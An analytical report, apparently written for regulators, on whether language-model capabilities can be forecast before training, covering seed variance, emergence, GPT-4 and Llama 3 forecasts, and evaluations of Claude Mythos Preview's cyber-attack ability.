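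The cause of the bend is in dispute. One explanation is that models must learn to answer multiple-choice questions before they can show any knowledge. Du and colleagues point out that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, and they think the examinations are just harder. This matters to evaluators because a model held back by the format might show its knowledge as soon as someone asked the questions another way.

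Wei and colleagues defined emergence by comparing smaller models with larger ones. Du and colleagues propose comparing models with higher and lower loss instead, which accounts for small models trained on a great deal of text. Their loss threshold of 2.2 depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so it is not directly comparable with other developers' losses, including those at which OpenAI has reported that abilities appear. Du and colleagues add that larger models may have no further thresholds.

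A long stretch of flat accuracy can also be mistaken for a permanent limit. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two older model families on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU. As the models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the loss on the answers fell by 31 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 19 to 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Marín describes this as a ceiling for those designs. The data are equally consistent with a threshold that the models had not reached, and the accuracy of Du and colleagues' models eventually rose on the full MMLU test.

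### The same training plan with different results

Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Developers usually train only one large model at each size, so each point on a chart of scores against size shows one of the possible outcomes.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size on sums of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that failed, with few in between. As model size increased, the share of runs scoring above 20 per cent rose gradually, while the most common score jumped from failure to success. In a similar counting experiment with 250 runs at each size, performance rose suddenly with model size for one seed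 and in an almost straight line for another.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a continuous metric. They took the highest loss on any token in an answer, which measures how close the model came to getting its weakest step right.

They repeated the exercise with a grammar task, in which models turned statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a cruder one based on word order, and the test showed which rule a model had learned. Most of the 80 runs with three layers scored around 70 per cent, while most runs with six layers scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but which rule they learned still depended on the seed.

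Training a large language model 80 times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two Qwen2.5 models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. The results for the smaller model depended on the share of MMLU questions:

- At 5 per cent, most of the 80 runs scored close to zero.
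- At 10 per cent, one group stayed near zero and the other scored 25 per cent or more. The loss on the answers showed the same split.
- Above 20 per cent, every run scored around 25 per cent or better.

The larger model already reached that level in every run at 10 per cent. The ordinary training loss varied smoothly between seeds, with no sign of two groups. Two runs with different abilities could therefore look alike to a regulator who saw only their losses.

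The MMLU result is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would score 25 per cent. The models in the successful runs had mainly learned to reply with a valid letter, although some had recovered a little knowledge. The experiment also can't show how much 80 separate pretraining runs would differ, because resetting two parts of a finished model leaves most of its abilities in place.

Some changes in these experiments were abrupt. In the addition task, models with one layer were perfect at the lengths they had practised but never managed longer sums, however wide the models were. Successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had enough layers or attention heads. Below that minimum, the chance of success was zero, so a forecaster would have learned nothing from training with more random seeds.

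### Learning where to look

A June 2026 study offers a reason for the jumps. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads set how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. The weights a head gives earlier tokens are called its attention pattern.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one test, the model saw a string of tokens, then the same string again without its last token, and had to supply the missing one. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned this, while some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at quite different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

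The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Late in training, neighbouring checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7 per cent of the run. The probability of a single token is a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jump.

Baherwani and colleagues then recorded each head's attention pattern just after the jump and imposed it on the checkpoint just before, without changing the parameters. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. When they imposed the patterns of the top 16 heads together, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. One of the important heads attended to the previous token, and another to the matching place in the first copy of the string. They found similar results when models had to repeat a word from earlier in the text,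 continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people was receiving something.

The intervention changed the outcome, which makes it stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and ability. The earlier model already had most of what it needed but was attending to the wrong parts of the input. However, it was only one checkpoint away from learning the skill anyway, and the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same example. The timing also differed between examples within the same task, so a score averaged over many examples would rise more gradually than the score on a single example.

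The researchers used artificial tasks in which they could make the right pattern harder to find without making the calculation harder. In one, each cell in a row depended on the cell in the same position in the previous row and that cell's two neighbours. Models learned this easily with short rows, but made no progress in 10,000 training steps when the rows had 512 cells. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the correct cells, the delay almost disappeared. In another task, the model computed each bit of a string from a few bits of an earlier one. With 32-bit strings, the models failed on all but the simplest patterns.

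The network's design also affected when skills appeared. More attention heads helped on both tasks. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a fixed learned way of mixing tokens, learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the task with rows of cells. In a small trial with four seeds, training on artificial sequences before ordinary training also made some skills appear earlier. A developer planning changes like these couldn't rely on the timing seen in older models.

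*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports an abrupt change in a model with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Across five seeds, the statistics of the model's words shifted at around 230 to 250 training passes, and the average length of its correct words soon rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The loss curves showed nothing unusual. I think this is weak evidence that a skill appeared abruptly. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so gradual progress on letters could produce much of the effect. The reported spurt in correct vocabulary also lasted from about pass 250 to pass 400, with slower growth afterwards.

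### Forecasts as probabilities

If the same training plan can produce a model with or without a skill, the best possible forecast is a probability. A developer could include the random seed in its plan, but nobody would know without doing the run whether that seed would produce the skill.

Suppose the chance that a run learns some skill is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent at four successive model sizes. A developer that trains one model at each of the first three sizes has a 25 per cent chance of seeing no successes. The fourth model will then probably have the skill, which will seem to have emerged suddenly. With 50 runs at each size, the developer would expect about 5, 15 and 30 successes at the first three sizes, and could predict from that trend that most runs at the fourth would succeed.

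So randomness makes the result of a single training run harder to predict, but the odds of success may still follow a smooth trend. Only someone who can pay for many runs can see that trend, and only above the minimum size at which any run succeeds. As with a short test, a few failures don't show that the chance of success is zero.

In several of these experiments, the uncertainty shrank as models grew, because nearly every large run succeeded. A skill that all of today's models have will almost certainly appear in the next one. The uncertain skills are those only just within reach, which are also the ones a regulator would worry about most. Small chances also add up across skills. If a planned model had a 10 per cent chance of acquiring each of 20 dangerous skills, and these chances were independent, it would have an 88 per cent chance of acquiring at least one.

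### Evidence that would carry over to frontier models

The models trained from scratch in the seed experiments had at most 410 million parameters. Du and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion but did not repeat their large runs. The experiments tested skills such as copying a string, adding numbers and forming a question. Planning an attack takes many such skills over a long series of steps, along with tools and a way to recover from mistakes. A model's ability to plan one might improve smoothly because so many components contribute, or it might be held back by one that develops late. None of the experiments followed models through the kind of post-training that developers now rely on.

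A developer could test whether random seeds matter at a more useful scale by training 20 models that differ only in their seed. If each used a thousandth of the computing power of a planned frontier run, together they would use 2 per cent of it. The developer would give all 20 the same post-training and score them with continuous metrics on separate steps of realistic attack tasks. If the models had similar losses but their scores on some steps split into two groups, the findings on small models would carry over to dangerous skills. If the scores were close together, one run at each size would be a reasonable guide.

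Researchers could use closely spaced checkpoints from a frontier run to test whether its skills also appear in jumps, and whether those jumps remain after averaging over many different examples. They could then repeat the attention experiment on checkpoints from before and after a jump. A success would suggest that the mechanism found in Pythia also operates in large models, but it would not by itself let researchers predict when a skill will appear.

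The most useful test for a licensing authority would be whether a developer's probabilities are accurate. Before a run, the developer would write down the chance that the finished model will have each of several hundred specific skills. One run can't show whether a 30 per cent forecast for a single skill was right, but if the forecasts are accurate, about 30 of every 100 skills given that chance should appear. Because related skills might appear or fail to appear together in a single run, the developer would have to repeat the test over several runs before anyone could trust the figures.

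## Forecasts of larger models checked against the results

A licensing authority would learn most from cases in which someone predicted a larger model's score from smaller models and then compared the prediction with the result. OpenAI published such a comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, and Meta published one for Llama 3 in 2024. Both forecasts were close to the actual scores, but they covered ordinary tests that the developers had chosen, and neither company quantified the error.

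### GPT-4's loss and coding score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one forecast of the model's loss and another of its programming ability. To forecast the loss, the company trained small models by the same methods as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and fitted this curve to their final losses:

L = aC^b + c

C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants set by the fit. Because b is negative, the loss falls towards the floor c as C grows. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not part of the training text. It used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without any results from that run, and the prediction was accurate.

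The programming forecast matters more for licensing because it concerns a skill. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and an answer counts only if the program works. OpenAI measured the pass rate, meaning the share of attempts that succeed, in models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The results roughly followed a power law:

average of −log(pass rate) = α/C^k

Here α and k are positive constants. If every problem had the same pass rate, that rate would be e^(−α/C^k). In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues used the same formula, with the number of parameters in place of computing power, to explain sudden jumps.

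OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

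This forecast is stronger evidence of predictability than any rescoring of old results, because it was made in advance and concerned a frontier model. But it was a forecast of the average logarithm of the pass rate, and people usually quote the average pass rate. A model that solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time has the same average logarithm as a model that solves both 30 per cent of the time. Yet the first model's average pass rate is 50 per cent and the second's is 30 per cent. Even a correct forecast of the average logarithm therefore leaves the average pass rate uncertain. That rate was 67 per cent for GPT-4 and 48 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

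A bigger limitation is that OpenAI could use a problem only if every model in the fit solved it at least once in many attempts, since otherwise there was no pass rate to extend. This excluded the problems that small models never solve, which are where a new ability would appear. Outsiders also can't repeat the forecast, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, computing power or training data. A regulator would need all of this information for the small models as well as the large one.

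### A trend that reversed

On another task, Hindsight Neglect, the results from smaller models suggested the wrong forecast for larger ones. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which collected tasks on which models get worse as they grow. The model reads about a bet and judges whether taking it was the right decision. For example, someone takes a bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $50, and happens to win. Taking the bet was still a mistake, because it loses $85 on average. The prompt includes solved examples, which *Agentic Large Language Models* describes as correctly labelled but misleading. Judging a bet by its outcome gives the right answers in the examples but the wrong answer to the test question.

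Models generally started near chance on this task and fell below it at around 10²² training operations. GPT-4 reversed the decline, though anyone extending the trend would have expected it to do badly. OpenAI reports no forecast for the task and cites it as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. Perhaps middle-sized models could pick up the misleading pattern but not work out the odds. Regulators shouldn't treat a score that falls as models get larger as evidence that the next model will lack the skill.

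### Meta's two-step forecast

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) sets out Meta's forecast for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Meta first trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations each, and found the best model size at each level of computing power. It then forecast the large model's score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, in two steps:

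1. It fitted a straight line relating computing power to the loss on the correct answers, which measures how much probability a model gives them.
2. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy.

The forecast was slightly too low. It was a long extrapolation, because the largest of the small runs used about 1/3,800 of the final model's computing power.

Forecasting in two steps helps because the loss on the correct answers can improve while accuracy is still flat. But the forecaster needs models spread along the S-shaped curve to know its shape. For the second step, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had been trained with more computing power than the small runs, on different text, and with a different way of splitting text into tokens. The forecast therefore relied partly on the previous generation of large models. If no existing model scored above chance on a test,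 a developer would have to guess where the curve starts to rise.

ARC Challenge was also a relatively easy benchmark to forecast, because GPT-4 had scored 96 per cent on it a year earlier. A model expected to score about the same would be near the top of the curve relating loss to accuracy, where errors in the predicted loss hardly affect the predicted accuracy. On a standard S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent, an error that shifts a forecast from 95 to 97 per cent would shift one of 50 per cent to 63. A regulator would care most about the steep middle of the curve when forecasting a dangerous skill.

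Meta also found that ending pretraining with practice questions from two mathematics tests improved an 8-billion-parameter model's results on those tests by 24.0 and 6.4 per cent, but made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. A forecast based on the smaller model would have overstated the benefit in this case, but another method might help only large models.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

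The central finding of *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) is that multiple-choice scores depend partly on the probability a model assigns to the wrong answers. They gave a dozen well-known multiple-choice tests to five families of public models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score tracked the computing power used to train it.

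When the score was the log probability of the correct answer, about 90 per cent of ARC Challenge questions had a correlation with computing power above 0.75. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total given to the listed options lowered that figure to about 40 per cent. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The Brier score, which Schaeffer's earlier team had used to smooth out jumps in performance, did not restore the correlations.

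The loss on the correct answer depends only on the probability the model gives that answer, out of everything it might write next. Accuracy depends on which listed option has the highest probability. The table shows three invented models answering one question with four options. The Brier score uses each option's share of the four options' total probability, and lower is better.

| Model | Probability of right option | Strongest wrong option | Each other wrong option | Loss on right option | Brier score | Answer |
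|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 1% | 3.9 | 0.48 | Right |
| Medium | 10% | 15% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.71 | Wrong |
| Large | 30% | 12% | 3% | 1.2 | 0.21 | Right |

The loss improves at every step, yet the medium model gets the question wrong and has the worst Brier score. To predict those two results, someone with a perfect forecast of the loss would still need to know how much probability each model gives to the strongest wrong option.

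Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this problem does not average out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so the average probability on wrong options is not enough to predict accuracy. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question separately, but leave open whether this would work. Probabilities on right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

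Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations in existing models and did not forecast a larger one. Meta's result shows that accuracy on a whole test can follow a usable curve even if results on individual questions are erratic. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention earlier work claiming that trends become clearer when researchers pool dozens of tests. Pooling is less useful to a licensing authority, which may need to know about a single dangerous skill. The problem with wrong answer options does not arise in tasks such as writing a program, where the model does not choose from a list.

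### How many tasks follow a simple curve

OpenAI and Meta each reported a successful forecast on a test they had chosen, which leaves open how often such forecasts would fail. Lourie and colleagues' 2025 re-analysis, which found that 18 of 46 tasks followed a smooth curve, gives some idea of the failure rate. They measured how well a formula fit existing results and did not try to predict a larger model's performance. A formula that fits the smaller models badly is a poor basis for a forecast, but a good fit does not guarantee a good forecast. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite the 18-of-46 figure as showing that most such curves fail to extrapolate, which the re-analysis did not test.

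The shape of a trend also depends on how researchers set up the test. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks, and on three of them the trends looked different:

- Accuracy on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The two studies offered different numbers of answer choices, which may matter for the reason that Schaeffer and colleagues give.
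- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared in the other study, which covered a wider range.
- MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter differed greatly.

Some of the irregular tasks might therefore become predictable with more models or a better test format. An authority would have to fix the format, the number of options and the range of model sizes before the developer drew its curve. Otherwise the developer could choose the version with the tidiest or most reassuring trend.

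### Finding where a score starts to rise

If all the small models score at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) addresses this problem with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. The researchers fine-tuned models on different fractions of a task's training examples and plotted accuracy against pretraining loss. Each plot is flat and then bends upwards, and with more examples the bend appears in weaker models. They extrapolated from these bends to predict the pretraining loss at which accuracy would start to rise in models that had no fine-tuning and saw only a few examples in the prompt.

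They tested this on MMLU, the GSM8K word problems, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical. On all four, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss, and often much closer. Whether that is close enough depends on the difference in computing power between the two losses. For the 10-billion-parameter model in the scaling-law example, reaching a loss 0.1 nats lower takes about nine times as much computing power, and reaching one 0.1 nats higher takes about a fifth as much. An error of that size could therefore lead to a forecast that the ability will appear in the wrong generation of models.

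The method predicts where a score will start to rise but not how high it will go, and the researchers checked it against models whose results they could already see. It could still be useful for licensing, because it gives some warning when ordinary scores are flat. To apply it to a dangerous task, a developer would have to collect training examples of that task and use them to make its small models better at it, under suitable security.

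*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) takes a different approach, fitting a common scale of capability to the benchmark scores of public models. An authority could do this without training anything or seeing a developer's private data. But the fit describes existing models, so to forecast an untrained model's score on a task, someone must first predict where that model will fall on the scale. A new training method could make that prediction wrong. The approach also needs meaningful scores from many models, which may not exist for a new test of a dangerous skill.

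### Small and unfinished models

Patel and colleagues try to detect progress in models that cannot yet solve a task. They give the model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each next token, for example by checking whether the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions. They can also give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model's predictions are uncertain. Combining ten measures of prediction with eight ways of weighting them gives 80 possible proxy metrics, or substitutes for the test score.

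Two of the three experiments only produce rankings. In one, the metrics ranked 18 existing models on difficult reasoning tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, against 0.36 for ordinary loss. In the other, researchers used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the better billion-parameter model. They got more than 85 per cent of the pairwise comparisons right, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's computing power. Such a ranking helps a developer choose its data, but it doesn't show a regulator how capable the resulting model will be or whether it will be dangerous.

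The remaining experiment does forecast scores, for later checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model. Patel and colleagues used results from the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Over ten multiple-choice tests, the proxy's average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for computing power. The proxy was the most accurate predictor on only five of the ten, and on one it was off by 6.9 points while the forecast from computing power was almost exact. A forecast that needs checkpoints from the model itself comes too late for a decision before training. Patel and colleagues have not shown that the curves for one model size apply to another, nor have they tested agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps.

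Lourie and colleagues' 2026 work on very small models forecasts only loss. Their best-tuned curve accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters, which takes about 60 times as much computing power to train as the largest model used to fit the curve. When they extended the curves much further, independent samples of 128 runs at each size gave widely different estimates of the floor that the loss approaches. Results from small models provide little information about this floor, but forecasts for very large models depend heavily on it.

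This uncertainty can change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. One design was better at every size they tested. In the extrapolation, the other eventually overtook it if each design had its own floor, but not if they shared one. They chose the first design anyway, partly because it was easier to tune. An authority deciding whether a model will exceed a danger threshold needs a smaller margin of error than a developer choosing between designs.

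Among the forecasts in the table, only those by OpenAI and Meta faced a test on a frontier model.

| Work | Quantity forecast | Check on a larger model | Ratio of computing power | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss | Loss on internal code | GPT-4 | At least 10,000 | Small, no figure |
| OpenAI, coding | Average log pass rate | GPT-4 | At least 1,000 | Small on most groups, no figure |
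| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Accuracy on one test | Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | About 3,800 | Slightly low, no figure |
| Lourie and colleagues, 2026 | Loss | Model with 268 million parameters | About 60 | Small after extensive tuning |
| Patel and colleagues | Accuracy later in the same run | None | About 18 | 2.4 points on average |

### What a usable forecast requires

To forecast a larger model's score, a developer needs an existing test, smaller models built in much the same way, and scores from those models that are distinguishable from chance or zero. Forecasts of hazardous capabilities only partly meet these conditions.

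Cyber skills are the easiest to test, because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice network succeeded. In biology, exam-style questions are easy to score, but measuring uplift takes human trials, which a developer would have to repeat for every small model in its series. The test must also stay out of the training data. OpenAI dropped BIG-bench from GPT-4's results after finding parts of it in the model's training data.

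Developers can usually supply small models made with the same recipe, and training them takes little extra computing power. Even the largest of Meta's small runs used less than 0.03 per cent of the computing power of the final one. An authority would need the developer to share the results or let someone verify them. Deciding what counts as the same recipe is harder. Meta's second step worked even though Llama 2 was trained on different text, but Lourie and colleagues warn that changing the data breaks the link between loss and capability. In one early comparison, GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. But to forecast how well a model could attack networks using tools, the small models would need the same post-training and tools, and they might be too weak to use the tools.

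Hazardous skills are the least likely to meet the last condition, because a model with a thousandth of the computing power may never complete a dangerous task. Suppose the success rate on a task follows OpenAI's formula, e^(−α/C^k), with k = 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration. The table shows how often smaller models would succeed at two tasks, one that the planned model completes half the time and one that it completes 3 per cent of the time.

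| Computing power compared with the planned model | Planned model succeeds 50% of the time | Planned model succeeds 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 33% | 1 in 260 |
| One hundredth | 18% | 1 in 6,700 |
| One thousandth | 6% | 1 in 1.2 million |

The developer could measure the easier task on small models. On the harder task, even a model with a tenth of the planned model's computing power would need hundreds of attempts to succeed once, and each attempt at a long cyber attack may take hours. Yet even a 3 per cent success rate could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. Forecasts therefore work best for skills that smaller models already have weakly, and worst for skills that would first appear in the planned model.

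Proxy metrics might extend the range of these forecasts, since a model that can't complete a cyberattack may still predict the next steps in an expert's record of one. Researchers could collect such records on practice networks. For biological weapons, the same method would require writing down an expert solution to the dangerous task, so researchers would probably have to use a harmless task that needs similar skills instead. They would then have to show that progress on the harmless task predicts progress on the dangerous one.

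## The record in cyber attack skills

The most disputed case of a sudden gain in cyber attack skills is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability and gave access mainly to organisations that would use it to secure software. Researchers still disagree over whether that ability rose suddenly or roughly followed the earlier trend.

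### The 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model must complete 32 steps to take over the network and steal data from a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

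| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's previous best) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | About the same as Mythos Preview's first version | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Shown only in a chart | 6 of 10 |

The average rose by 38 per cent between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which looks like a large but ordinary improvement. The rise in full completions, from none to three in ten, looks like a new ability, but Opus 4.6 had already come close. An independent analyst points out in *How good is Mythos?* that Opus 4.6's best attempt reached 28 steps.

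Ten attempts are also too few to measure a completion rate well. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally likely to finish, and 3 of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would belong to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The newer checkpoint's six successes against none for Opus 4.6 are much harder to explain by luck, since the same calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 185.

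The step counts gave some warning that a model would soon finish. The earlier p^L calculation implied that a model averaging 24 of 32 steps would almost never succeed, but it assumed that the model tries every step, even after failing one. On AISI's network the steps form a chain, so an attempt that gets stuck at step 17 scores 16. If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at its first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would finish 22 per cent of its attempts, and one averaging 22 would finish 46 per cent. AISI observed 0 per cent for Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, and 30 per cent for Mythos Preview, which averaged 22. The last steps may be harder than the rest, although luck could explain either gap. Mythos Preview's completions would still have been less surprising to a forecaster who had seen Opus 4.6's step counts than to one who had seen only its zero completions.

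*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the same attack in a third way, grouping the 32 steps into nine milestones and giving credit for each milestone reached. This is coarser than counting steps, so a model can make some progress without raising its score.

AISI's second practice network, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It shows how difficulty with one part of a test can prevent the test from measuring a model's other abilities. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished the simulation, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. The newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

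Both networks are easier targets than most real ones because they have no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

### How fast the length of cyber tasks has grown

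AISI measures progress across many models with a set of shorter tasks that each test a particular skill. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the length grows by a factor of 2.8 at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. An authority that had used the first estimate to judge a training plan would have had to roughly double its one-year forecast within three months, before Mythos Preview existed.

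Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Even at the faster rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, a little over six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because it starts from one model rather than from the fitted trend, and six tasks are a small sample.

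These models do so well that AISI can no longer measure how far above the trend they are. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so it can't tell at what length they would begin to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget for the 32-step attack, to keep scores comparable over time. Without that limit, success rates are too high to calculate a task length.

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the others. The trend before Mythos Preview does not depend much on any one model, since leaving out each model in turn gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using results from METR, a research non-profit. AISI does not treat its curve as a prediction and says it is unclear whether the two new models are an isolated break from the trend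 or the start of a faster one.

### Estimates of how far ahead it was

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated the size of the jump by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Scores had risen in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

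*How good is Mythos?* reached a different conclusion a month earlier. It found that Mythos Preview was almost exactly on trend on Microsoft's CTI-REALM, which tests whether a model can write rules for detecting attacks, and on CyberGym, which uses 1,507 past software flaws. Pooling these results with AISI's gave a median estimate of 0.75 months ahead of trend, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months.

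In the system card for the model, Anthropic looked at general ability instead of cyber skills alone. It combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into a version of another Epoch index. By that measure, its models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the latest period as before, depending on where it divided the periods. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the model was "right about on trend" for its size and computing power, but he gave no figures.

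| Reading | Tests | Compared with | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Single-skill cyber tasks | Leading models since late 2024, by date | Well above trend, distance unclear |
| Epoch AI | About fifteen cyber benchmarks | Models since early 2025, by date | 7 months ahead (3 to 13) |
| *How good is Mythos?* | AISI's tests, CTI-REALM and CyberGym | Earlier record scores, by date | 0.75 months ahead (90th percentile 2.6) |
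| Anthropic | Hundreds of general benchmarks | Its own earlier models, by date | Progress 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast |
| Ball | None named | Models of similar size and computing power | On trend |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about which version of the model people tested. The AISI and Microsoft results available to the analyst came from an early checkpoint, which Epoch AI agrees was very close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version in April. AISI's result rose from 3 to 6 completions in ten, which shows how much a checkpoint can matter, and AISI remarks that capability jumps don't always require a new model release. A forecast used to grant a licence before training would therefore have to cover later versions of the model as well as the first one that works.

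The choice of test matters even more. Mythos Preview scored 83 per cent on CyberGym and Opus 4.6 scored 67. The analyst thinks CyberGym scores still have room to rise and calls the test the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects that models have nearly reached the highest possible score. It found that about 5 per cent of the flaws are too vaguely described to identify, and it thinks models lose more points because the instructions don't make clear that they must use only the flaw they were given. If every task is solvable, Mythos Preview cut the failure rate by about half, from 33 to 17 per cent. If these problems make 15 per cent of the tasks impossible (an illustrative figure), it cut the failure rate on the remaining tasks ninefold, from about 21 to 2 per cent.

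Much of Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch AI's index comes from harder tests, including two that appeared after most of the early comparisons. These tests mostly measure exploit development, or turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It's much less clear that the model was a big advance in finding flaws. After its release, 21 organisations together reported 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

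The baseline period can also change how much progress appears to have sped up. Suppose a developer's models have been gaining 1 point a month, and a new model scores 6 points above that trend. If the previous model came out two months earlier, the gain is 8 points in two months, four times the usual rate. Measured from a model that came out six months earlier, the same model's gain is 12 points in six months, only twice the usual rate. Anthropic's wide range of ratios comes from this kind of choice, with only a few models on either side of the dividing point. Anthropic also found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score uncertain.

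Comparing the model only with Anthropic's earlier ones is also a problem, because a developer's progress can speed up simply because it is catching up with rivals. The analyst read Anthropic's chart as showing Mythos Preview 5 to 7 months ahead of the company's trend. On public benchmarks that included other developers' models, the lead in general ability fell to 1 or 2 months.

Most of these comparisons put the date on the horizontal axis, so their results depend on which date is used. The analyst dated other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement. If Anthropic had released it to everyone two months later, an estimate of 7 months ahead would have become 5. Plotting cost instead of date would favour GPT-5.5, which was four or five times cheaper per token.

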